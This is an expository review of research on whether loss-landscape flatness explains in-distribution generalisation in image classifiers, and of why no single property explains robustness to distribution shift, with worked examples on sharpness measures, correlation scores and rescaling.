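# Why one property may explain in-distribution generalisation while none explains out-of-distribution robustness

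## Generalisation, distribution shift and what it means to explain them

A neural network generalises when it performs well on data it was not trained on. The new data may come from the same source as the training data, or the source may have changed, as when a network trained on photographs has to recognise drawings. Researchers have looked for a measurable property of the trained network that explains its success in each case. When the source is the same, a well-known candidate is the flatness of the loss landscape, which is roughly how little a small change to the weights worsens the network's fit to its training data. When the source has changed, there are many candidates, and each seems to work for some kinds of changed data and some sets of networks but fail for others. It is unclear how deep this difference goes, partly because different people have studied the two cases using different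 measures.

### One classifier, several test sets

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label. The label depends on the classifier's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A modern network has millions of them. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels of the training images. The weights stay fixed after training, and the simplest summary of the result is the error, the share of images that the network labels wrongly. Accuracy is one minus the error.

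The training examples are draws from a probability distribution P_tr(X, Y) over images X and labels Y, and the test examples are draws from P_te(X, Y). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the ordinary learning problem by P_tr = P_te and the out-of-distribution problem by P_tr ≠ P_te. Test data are in-distribution (ID) in the first case and out-of-distribution (OOD) in the second. A distribution shift is a particular way in which the two distributions differ. Because the definition of OOD requires only that they differ, it covers both a change of camera and a change of subject. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Even among solvable shifts, one model can hardly handle all of them at once.

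On ID data, researchers usually try to explain the generalisation gap, which is the error on new ID data minus the error on the training data. A network that mislabels 40% of both datasets has a gap of zero despite its high error.

The running example is ResNet-50, a convolutional network that vision researchers have used heavily since 2015. Its training data come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports that the original version has an ID accuracy of 76.15%, the share of the 50,000 images in the standard validation set that it labels correctly.

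If one of those images shows a golden retriever on a lawn, a fresh test set would contain a different retriever from the same source, chosen by the same selection process. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such a set, ImageNetV2, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They searched Flickr for images from a similar period, gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions and sampled 10,000 images. ResNet-50 classifies 63.14% of them correctly, which is lower than its accuracy on the original test set. The drop is too large to be chance, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues attribute it to the new images being slightly harder than the originals.

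A noisy copy of the photo shows the same retriever on the same lawn, with random speckle added to the pixels. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) reports that strong Gaussian noise reduces accuracy from 76.13% to 35.56%. Gavrikov and Keuper report an average accuracy of 41.12% over 19 artificial corruptions at five strengths each. Accuracy is even lower on drawings, with ResNet-50 reaching 24.09% on ImageNet-Sketch. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced this dataset, which has 50 images per class, most of them taken directly from Google searches for "sketch of" plus the class name.

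In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, as with the noisy copy, and natural if the images are unmodified, as with the fresh test set. The fresh test set, ImageNetV2, is a borderline case. Gavrikov and Keuper classify it as ID, whereas Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues had counted it as OOD in *Models Out Of Line* (2022). OOD fits the definition better, because Recht and colleagues matched the original procedure as closely as they could and still got a measurably different distribution.

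### Flat and sharp minima

The loss landscape is the training loss viewed as a surface, with the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. Training moves downhill on this surface until it settles near a low point, called a minimum. The sharpness of a minimum is how much the loss rises when the weights move a given small distance away from it, and a minimum where the loss rises little is called flat.

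Suppose a network has a single weight w and two minima, both with a training loss of zero. The loss is 0.5w² around the flat minimum, at w = 0, and 50(w − 5)² around the sharp one, at w = 5. Moving w by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.005 at the flat minimum and to 0.5 at the sharp one. Now suppose the test sample differs a little from the training sample, so that the loss on new data follows the same curve shifted 0.1 to the right. Since w stays where training left it, the test loss is also 0.005 at the flat minimum and 0.5 at the sharp one, so the same mismatch raises the loss a hundred times as much at the sharp minimum.

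The example assumes that the test curve keeps its shape and shifts sideways by about the same amount in both valleys. This is plausible when the training and test sets are large samples from one distribution. But if a model is trained on photographs and tested on sketches, the landscape may change in ways that a small sideways shift cannot describe.

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber looked for flat minima, which are large connected regions of weight space where the error stays similarly small. They did so because the weights there can be specified coarsely, in few bits, and the principle of minimum description length links short descriptions to good generalisation. Their algorithm lowered the training error and the required precision together. On a small noisy classification task, it came within 0.25 percentage points of the best achievable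 error in all ten trials, while ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. The journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997), gave the argument a Bayesian form.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) brought flatness into modern deep learning with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They wanted to know why networks do worse on test data when each training step averages over a large batch of examples instead of a small one. One of their six cases was a deep convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Both batch sizes reached 99.99% accuracy on the training images. Test accuracy was 89.24% with small batches and 87.26% with large ones, so the generalisation gaps were 10.75 and 12.73 points. (Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the difference in test accuracy between the two batch sizes.) Their sharpness score, based on the largest rise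 in training loss within a small box around the final weights, was about 9 for small batches and 925 for large. They suggested that the noise in small-batch steps pushes the weights out of sharp valleys in the training loss, so that they settle only in flat ones.

Two objections followed quickly. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) was a direct reply, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) summarises the counter-argument that large batches mean fewer weight updates, and that the deficit disappears with enough updates. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 to the sharpness measure itself. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But adding 0.1 to b raises the product to 1.1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the function looks much sharper in its second form. Adaptive sharpness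 avoids this by scaling each perturbation to the size of the weight, so that a 10% increase in b gives 1.1 in both cases.

Better measures of sharpness have not settled whether flatter minima generalise better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used measures that resist such rescaling and found that networks trained with weight decay or data augmentation often end in sharper minima than networks trained without them, yet generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared networks trained on a full dataset with networks trained on a small fraction of it, using the loss landscape of that fraction. The networks trained on the full dataset sat in much smaller, sharper minima but were far more accurate on test data. When the paper varied the batch size instead, flatter minima did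 go with higher test accuracy, as in Keskar's experiments. So the direction of the relationship between sharpness and generalisation depends on what produced the differences between the minima.

### Robustness apart from accuracy

OOD accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness, because networks that are better on ID data tend to be better everywhere. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy but has lost 14 points against 5. To separate the two effects they took 78 standard ImageNet models and fitted a curve β that gives the OOD accuracy one would expect at each level of ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is what it achieves beyond that:

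ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues had already fitted a line that predicts new accuracy as 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points. For ResNet-50 it predicts 64.3%, but the measured accuracy is 63.14%. ResNet-50's effective robustness is therefore about −1.2 points, which makes it an ordinary model on this shift. (Taori and colleagues fit their curve to rescaled accuracies, which changes such figures slightly.) A network with the same ID accuracy and 70% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of +5.7 points. A model with zero effective robustness still loses the usual amount of accuracy under the shift.

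A positive ρ is not always desirable, because a training method can raise ρ by lowering ID accuracy. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Among ResNet-50 models, however, accuracy on those frames was on average 8.5 points lower with such training than without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

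### Scoring a property across a pool of models

Testing whether a property is associated with performance requires a model pool, which is a set of trained networks with both quantities measured on each. Five of the networks that Recht and colleagues tested illustrate how the usual scores work, with in-distribution accuracy as the property.

| Network | ID accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
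|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Rank correlation depends only on order. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of networks that the two quantities put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five networks make ten pairs. ID accuracy and ImageNetV2 accuracy agree on all ten, so τ = 1. ID accuracy and the drop agree on one pair (Inception and DenseNet) and disagree on nine, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the differences between each network's two ranks, is −0.9 for ID accuracy and the drop.

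R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on another accounts for. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not show whether the relationship is positive or negative. It is 0.999 for ID accuracy against ImageNetV2 accuracy and 0.56 for ID accuracy against the drop in accuracy.

Removing AlexNet, one of the five networks, raises R-squared for the accuracy drop to 0.71 but weakens τ to −0.67. The only concordant pair depends on a difference of 0.1 points, well within the sampling error. Published studies use larger pools, but their results also depend on which networks are included. The
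choice of outcome matters a great deal as well, since ID accuracy here predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly but the accuracy drop only moderately.

### What "explain" can mean

Such scores support claims of different strength, but researchers use "explain" for all of them. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2011) found that researchers commonly confuse explanation with prediction across the sciences that use statistical models. For properties of neural networks, it helps to distinguish three meanings of "explain".

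In the weakest sense, a property explains performance if ranking a given pool of models by that property roughly ranks them by performance. This requires only a high rank correlation.

A more demanding sense of explaining generalisation is predicting it in new settings, with other datasets, depths, widths or learning rates. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, and so judges a property by its largest expected error over a family of settings rather than its average error. A property that ranks networks perfectly in nine settings and exactly backwards in the tenth has an average τ of 0.8 but a worst case of −1. A theory also needs to apply broadly. Accuracy on held-out data estimates ID performance very closely, but Dziugaite and colleagues consider it nearly empty as a theory because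 the estimate is tied to every detail of one network and one dataset.

In the strongest, causal sense, a property explains performance if changing that property alone changes performance. Correlation cannot establish this, since a training setting such as batch size may affect both the property and performance, as Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the boundary with the widest margin. A valid bound on its error grows with the size of its weight vector and may track the real error well. But doubling every weight after training raises the bound without changing any predictions, so the error stays the same. The weight size was a by-product of how the data and the training rule interact. Under suitable assumptions, a predictor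 that holds up under every possible intervention is the causal one, so the causal and predictive senses coincide in that extreme case.

### The contrast and its two sources

The best-known statement of this contrast comes from Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. They measured eight properties of image classifiers, including ID accuracy and how smoothly a network's predictions change as one image gradually changes into another, and compared them with accuracy on a range of shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They concluded that "no one single metric rules them all". They contrasted this with the ID case, where a property such as flatness "can reasonably explain generalization performance".

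Fridovich-Keil and colleagues base the first half of that statement, on OOD robustness, on their own experiments. For the second half, on in-distribution generalisation, they cite Jiang and colleagues, who had related dozens of properties to the generalisation gap in controlled training sweeps. The eight properties that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured do not include flatness, so they did not test it on either kind of data. They also describe their experiments as "correlational rather than causal", so "explain" cannot be read causally in the OOD half.

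The in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) results differ in more than the data. Jiang and colleagues predicted the generalisation gap, scored by rank correlation, in networks they had trained for the purpose. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues predicted accuracy, scored by R-squared, in pools that included pruned networks and large pretrained ones. The standard for success also differed. A property had to be the best predictor on shift after shift on OOD data, whereas flatness only had to do reasonably well on ID data. Some of the contrast could therefore come from how the question was posed, and the first thing to check is how well flatness does on ID data under the stricter standard.

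## Controlled training sweeps: does flatness track in-distribution generalisation?

The best-known evidence that flatness correlates with ID generalisation comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained thousands of small convolutional networks under systematically varied settings and computed more than 40 measures for each. A form of sharpness predicted the networks' ranking by generalisation gap better than any other measure, ordering about three in four pairs correctly. Later studies dispute how strong this evidence is, because the result depends on how one scores a measure and which version of flatness one computes.

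### Thousands of networks with the same training loss

The sweep used three values for each of seven hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. Depth was 2, 4 or 8 blocks of layers, width was 192, 384 or 768 channels, and batch size was 32, 64 or 128. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, was 0, 25% or 50%. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, had three strengths, including zero. The other two were the learning rate, which scales each training step, and the optimiser, which is the rule for turning gradients into steps. Training every combination on CIFAR-10 produced 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Jiang and colleagues ran this sweep five times and repeated it once on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

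Each network trained until its cross-entropy loss on the training data reached 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalisation gap. The sweep left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) for a similar reason. Augmented networks generalise better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so any measure that reflects the training loss would seem to predict generalisation merely because it separated augmented networks from the others.

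Because of this design, almost every network labels over 99% of its training images correctly, so its generalisation gap nearly equals its test error. Ranking the networks by gap therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, although the choice between the two matters in other comparisons.

### Three ways to score a measure

The simplest score is Kendall's τ between the measure and the gap over all the networks. Jiang and colleagues point out that a measure can get a high τ cheaply. Suppose four networks have these gaps, and some measure gives them these values:

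| Network | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, batch size 32 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 blocks, batch size 128 | 22 | 3 |
| 8 blocks, batch size 32 | 14 | 2 |
| 8 blocks, batch size 128 | 16 | 1 |

The measure orders all four pairs that differ in depth correctly, but puts both pairs that differ only in batch size in the wrong order. Its τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, which looks like modest success even though the measure gets the effect of batch size backwards.

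The second score, Ψ, corrects for this. For each hyperparameter, τ is computed within small groups of networks that differ only in that hyperparameter, and ψ is the average over the groups. Ψ is the mean of the seven ψ values. In the example, ψ is 1 for depth and −1 for batch size, so Ψ is 0. In the real sweep, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and at random otherwise would have τ = 0.362 but Ψ = 0.11, because a single hyperparameter can add at most 1/7 to Ψ.

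A high Ψ could still arise because a hyperparameter such as batch size affects the measure and the gap separately. The third score is meant to detect such cases. It is based on mutual information, which here is how much knowing which of two networks has the higher value of the measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. Jiang and colleagues computed it with the values of up to two hyperparameters already known, divided it by the total uncertainty so that the score runs from 0 to 1, and kept the lowest result over all choices of hyperparameters. For example, the number of parameters depends only on depth and width, so it adds nothing once both are known and its score is exactly 0.

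### Results of the sweep

The best-performing measure was magnitude-aware sharpness, a form of adaptive sharpness. It is one divided by the largest perturbation, as a fraction of each weight's size, that keeps the training error within 10% even in the worst direction. A network that tolerates changes of 20% scores 5, and a sharper one that tolerates only 5% scores 20.

Two of the measures compared with flatness come from generalisation bounds, which are mathematical guarantees that the test error stays below some ceiling. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, then adds up the products. The spectral bound is based mainly on the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, multiplied across all layers. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also scored the true generalisation gap after adding random noise to it. The table gives their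 CIFAR-10 results.

| Measure | τ, all networks | Ψ | ψ for dropout | Conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 | 0.054 |
| Sharpness without the scaling | 0.399 | 0.406 | −0.326 | 0.026 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.024 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.119 | 0.033 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0 | 0 |
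| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.762 | 0.036 |
| True gap, noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.657 | 0.164 |
| True gap, noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.050 |

A larger spectral bound should go with a larger generalisation gap, but for all seven hyperparameters it went with a smaller one. The number of parameters also correlates with the gap in the wrong direction, because the bigger networks in this sweep generalised better.

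Magnitude-aware sharpness has a higher Ψ than the true gap with two points of noise. But its τ over the whole pool is far lower than that of the same noisy gap, and only a little higher than that of the gap with five points of noise. This is probably because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps, so a little noise reorders them, whereas networks that differ in several settings have gaps too far apart for the noise to matter. The noisy gap therefore does much better over the whole pool than within the groups. Sharpness does not improve in the same way. Its errors seem to be systematic, as they would be if the same sharpness corresponded to different gaps in a shallow network with dropout and a deep network without it.

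Magnitude-aware sharpness does worst on dropout, where it scores only 0.148, and sharpness without the scaling ranks the networks backwards more often than not. Yet more dropout almost always meant a smaller gap in this sweep, and ranking networks by dropout rate alone scores 0.969. Dropout therefore improves generalisation mostly in ways that flatness does not capture. Magnitude-aware sharpness does far better on depth (0.824), learning rate (0.762) and weight decay (0.741).

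The result for weight decay is hard to reconcile with the finding by Mason-Williams and colleagues that weight decay often leads to sharper minima that generalise better, though they used different networks and sharpness measures. They found the same for data augmentation, which this sweep excluded, so the average of 0.516 leaves out one of the known difficult cases.

The results change little when the experiment is repeated. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.003 for τ and 0.006 for Ψ, and on SVHN the same sharpness measure scored 0.568 and 0.517. But when Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, magnitude-aware sharpness fell to 0.361 and 0.256, behind the path norm at 0.389 and 0.345. Sharpness therefore outperforms the other measures for networks that have fitted their training data almost completely, but it may not do so for others.

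### What a correlation near 0.5 supports

With no ties, a measure puts a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the right order. Magnitude-aware sharpness has a τ of 0.484, so it orders 74% of pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing. For a rough comparison with studies that use R-squared, one can assume that sharpness and the gap follow a joint normal distribution. This τ then corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.47, meaning that flatness accounts for about half of the variation in the gap.

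Flatness therefore explains generalisation in the weakest sense, by roughly ranking models according to how well they generalise. It also did best among about 40 candidates, several of which had theory behind them. But it leaves half of the variation unexplained and barely tracks the effect of dropout, so it is at most one part of an explanation.

The evidence for a causal link is weaker. The conditional information score of 0.054 is about the same as the score for the true gap with five points of noise added, so some association survives when two hyperparameters are known. However, the score doesn't show the direction of the association, and one version of the spectral bound scored slightly higher, at 0.056, while ranking the networks backwards. Dziugaite and colleagues also argue that if three or more hyperparameters affect both the measure and the gap, the others can still create a spurious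 link when two are fixed. Fixing all seven does not solve this, because nothing then varies and the score is always zero.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe Ψ as a small step towards causal claims. They also note that they studied only small convolutional classifiers on two image datasets. The sweep provides no evidence about transformers, the architecture behind most large current models, or about networks that start from pretrained weights.

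### Scoring the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues kept the idea of a large sweep but rejected the averaging. Their unit is a pair of configurations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as two networks that are alike except that one has three blocks and the other four. They call each such pair an environment. They trained every configuration ten times with different random seeds, which gives 100 comparisons per environment. The sign-error of a measure C is the share of comparisons in which it predicts the wrong direction of change in the gap G:

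SE = ½ · E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)]

Here the prime marks the second network of the pair. A sign-error of 0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the measure is wrong every time. Ignoring ties, the average sign-error is (1 − Ψ)/2, so the Ψ of 0.516 for magnitude-aware sharpness corresponds to 0.24. Dziugaite and colleagues instead report the robust sign-error, which is the highest sign-error in any environment.

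The maximum fits their view that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, and it reveals failures that an average hides. An average of 0.24 could come from a measure that is wrong about a quarter of the time in every setting, which might be noise, or from one that is always right in about three quarters of the settings and always wrong in the rest, which means it leaves out something specific. Only a breakdown by setting can distinguish these two cases.

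Their sweep covered five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes (from 6,250 to 50,000 images) and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. That makes 1,000 configurations and 10,000 training runs, of which 300 failed to fit the data well enough. The networks used no dropout or weight decay. They also discarded comparisons in which the gaps differed too little to tell apart on a test set of 10,000 images, which their formula puts at a difference of about two percentage points. Width hardly changed the gap, so only 328 of 4,000 width environments remained. Jiang and colleagues applied no such filter, so some of the errors in their scores probably concern differences that were not real.

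After 1.6 million comparisons, all 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1. For each of them there was at least one environment in which it predicted the wrong direction with every seed. Many measures were nevertheless right in most environments, and the failures depended heavily on which hyperparameter changed:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data shrinks the gap. A few that multiply the norms of the layers sometimes grew with more data, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
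- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. A magnitude-aware flatness measure did well when depth went from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, some measures, including the path norm, made no errors about depth at all.
- **Learning rate.** Measures based on the norms of the weights did better than the rest.

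The result for depth conflicts with the earlier sweep. On CIFAR-10, no measure in this study did much better than chance on average when depth changed, whereas magnitude-aware sharpness had reached a ψ of 0.824 for depth. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because the two sets of networks differ too much, noting that most of the earlier networks used dropout and none of theirs did. If so, how well a measure does on one hyperparameter depends on the values of the others, and an average hides this dependence.

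The 24 measures in this study do not include worst-direction sharpness, which did best in the first sweep. The flatness measures among them all use random perturbations of the weights. In the first sweep, the magnitude-aware measure with random perturbations scored 0.365 and 0.315, well below the worst-direction version. The finding that every measure fails somewhere therefore does not strictly cover the strongest candidate, although that candidate's low score on dropout gives little reason to expect that it would never fail.

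The maximum is also a severe standard, because one bad environment among thousands is enough to push a measure to 1. When Dziugaite and colleagues pooled environments that share the same change, such as all the comparisons of two blocks with three, the highest sign-error of the magnitude-aware flatness measure fell well below 1. In a separate test, they predicted the size of the generalisation gap instead of its direction, again judging measures by their worst case. Many measures beat a constant guess, with flatness and the path norm among the best. Flatness therefore carries information about generalisation in a wide range of settings, but it is not reliable in all of them.

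This changes the contrast with OOD robustness, where no property is the best predictor on every shift. The equivalent standard on ID data is that a single property be right in every training setting, and none of the 24 measures meets it. Flatness looks successful on ID data partly because people have judged it by its average performance.

### Measures that move while the test error does not

A sweep of this kind tests whether a measure changes when the generalisation gap changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, instead tested whether a measure stays the same when the gap does. They changed one training setting at a time, in ways that barely affected test error, and plotted each measure against training set size. Many of the curves changed shape completely.

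| Measure | Networks and data | Change in training | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | ResNet-50, FashionMNIST | Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 | From values near 0.1 with no clear trend to a start above 100,000 and a steep fall |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | DenseNet-121, FashionMNIST | Momentum SGD to Adam | From a steady fall to a U-shape |
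| Inverse margin (one over the network's lead for the correct label) | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 | From a smooth fall to one that stalls midway |
| PAC-Bayes bounds | ResNet-50, FashionMNIST | Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 | Two versions of the bound swap places |
| Number of parameters | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 | None |

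FashionMNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and SGD and Adam are optimisers. PAC-Bayes bounds are generalisation bounds that combine the size of the weights with their tolerance to random perturbation. Some measures also keep changing after learning seems to have finished. For example, with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm kept rising after the network had fitted every training image.

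Two networks with similar test errors may still compute different functions, so a measure could be right to give them different values. Zhang and Louis provide a stricter test, in which the functions are identical. In many networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. For such networks, they prove that ordinary training is equivalent to training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay. Both runs compute the same function at every step, but in the second the weights keep growing. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights can therefore become orders of magnitude larger in the second run than in the first, even though their predictions are the same. Adaptive sharpness avoids this particular problem.

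The PAC-Bayes bound that many regard as one of the most reliable fails differently. It is less sensitive to the training settings than the path norm, but its values are nearly the same for MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' test errors on the three differ widely. This would rule it out as an explanation of why some datasets are harder than others, but it is weaker evidence against the claim the sweeps tested, that flatness ranks networks trained on the same dataset by how well they generalise.

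Zhang and Louis also propose an instability score. They take all pairs of networks whose test errors lie within a small margin of each other, such as one percentage point, and find the median difference in the logarithm of the measure. A score of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks that perform equally well. To isolate the effect of the training settings, they subtract the part due to random seeds alone. The path norm, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures all had high scores, while the number of parameters scored zero. A low score does not guarantee that a measure predicts generalisation, since the number of parameters had a slight correlation in the wrong direction in the first sweep.

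The same difficulty affects the alternative Zhang and Louis favour, a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. The bound orders the three datasets correctly and tracks the fall in error as the training set grows. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for every optimiser, learning rate and batch size, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. In the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, most of the variation that flatness was supposed to explain came from settings of that kind.

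### Counting the steep directions

Another response is to keep flatness and change how one measures it. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues h₁, h₂, … give the curvature of the loss landscape along independent directions. Common measures of sharpness use the largest eigenvalue or the trace, which is the sum of them all. Shoham and colleagues use the soft rank instead:

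rank_λ(H) = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is much greater than λ and as nearly 0 if it is much smaller, so the soft rank is roughly the number of steep directions. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.001. The trace is about 101 and the soft rank is 1.00 + 0.99 + 0.09 = 2.08. If the largest eigenvalue rises to 1,000, the trace grows almost tenfold, while the soft rank stays at 2.08.

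The argument for this measure comes from classical statistics. Suppose a model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match the actual frequencies, and that its errors are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. Then, for large training sets and weak weight decay, the expected gap is approximately the soft rank divided by the number of training examples. This gap is a difference in loss, whereas the earlier sweeps used a difference in error. The measure also avoids the rescaling objection by Dinh and colleagues. Rescaling changes the weight decay penalty even when it leaves the network's function unchanged, so a network trained with weight decay cannot be rescaled freely.

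To test it, Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with the images reduced to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute the full matrix. They varied the weight decay, learning rate, batch size and number of training images. Using only training data, and the closely related Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian, they found a τ of 0.84 between the soft rank and the gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. Larger networks would require approximations of the soft rank that take less compute, and these gave τ values of 0.78 and 0.68.

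These figures suggest that much of the disagreement about flatness comes from the choice of measure, because the trace and the soft rank describe the same curvature but differ greatly in how well they predict generalisation. But the soft rank's 0.84 is not directly comparable with the 0.484 of magnitude-aware sharpness. The pool mixes three datasets of very different difficulty and seven strengths of weight decay, the strongest ten million times the weakest. The weight decay strength, λ, also appears in the formula for the soft rank, so part of the correlation could come from that setting, much as a measure that depends only on depth gets a respectable τ. A score like Ψ, computed within each hyperparameter, would measure this effect, but Shoham and colleagues report only the correlation over the whole pool.

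They do report that the soft rank becomes less reliable as networks overfit. If a model is not calibrated, the gap also depends on the ratio of the model's error to its own uncertainty. This ratio falls towards zero on the training set as the network fits the labels with growing confidence, but it can become very large on new data, so it can no longer be estimated from the training data. Nearly all the networks in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues fitted more than 99% of their training images. This is the range where the soft rank should be least reliable and where magnitude-aware sharpness had its best results.

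## Sharpness measured against both ordinary and shifted test data

The sweeps by Jiang and colleagues and by Dziugaite and colleagues tested flatness on ID data only. Testing whether flatness predicts performance on ID data but not on OOD data requires comparing the same measure, for the same networks, with both kinds of performance. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) did this for six pools of image and language models. Flatter models were not reliably better on either kind of data, and in one pool they were clearly worse on most of the OOD data.

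### Rescaling a network changes its sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the rescaling objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Their argument relies on the ReLU, an operation between layers that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number *a* also multiplies its output by *a*, so one can multiply all the weights in one layer by *a* and divide those in the next layer by *a* without changing the network's output for any input.

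A tiny network has one weight u before the ReLU and one weight v after it. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. For positive u, the output is uv and the squared-error loss is (uv − 1)². The weights u = v = 1 give zero loss. Rescaling with a = 4 gives u = 4 and v = 0.25, which compute the same function.

| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 4, v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature of the loss, 2(u² + v²) | 4 | 32.1 |
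| Loss after subtracting 0.25 from v | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Loss after reducing v by 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

In the second network, subtracting 0.25 sets v to zero, so the output is zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues use the same trick in their general proof, shrinking one layer until a small step can set its weights to zero. Every minimum therefore has an equivalent with high sharpness. They can also make the largest curvature as large as they like. So if one network generalises better than another, some rescaled copy of the better network generalises just as well as the original but is sharper than the worse one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, the size of the connected region of low loss, cannot be used to rank these networks' minima because the region is infinitely large around every one.

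The objection is about how sharpness is defined. It does not show that ordinary training produces such lopsided networks, so it leaves open how much rescaling has distorted the measured correlations.

### Adaptive sharpness

As the last row of the table illustrates, adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling problem. Its worst-case version is the largest rise in the training loss L when every weight wᵢ may change by at most a fraction ρ of its size:

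S_max = max [L(w + δ) − L(w)], over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|

Average-case adaptive sharpness is the mean rise when the changes are random:

S_avg = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), where each δᵢ has a spread proportional to ρ|wᵢ|

Average-case and worst-case sharpness each have the same value for the two small networks above. Near a minimum and for small ρ, the average case depends on the total curvature over all directions, while the worst case depends on the curvature in the steepest direction. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the worst case depends mainly on the slope of the loss. This matters for large models, which people often do not train to zero error.

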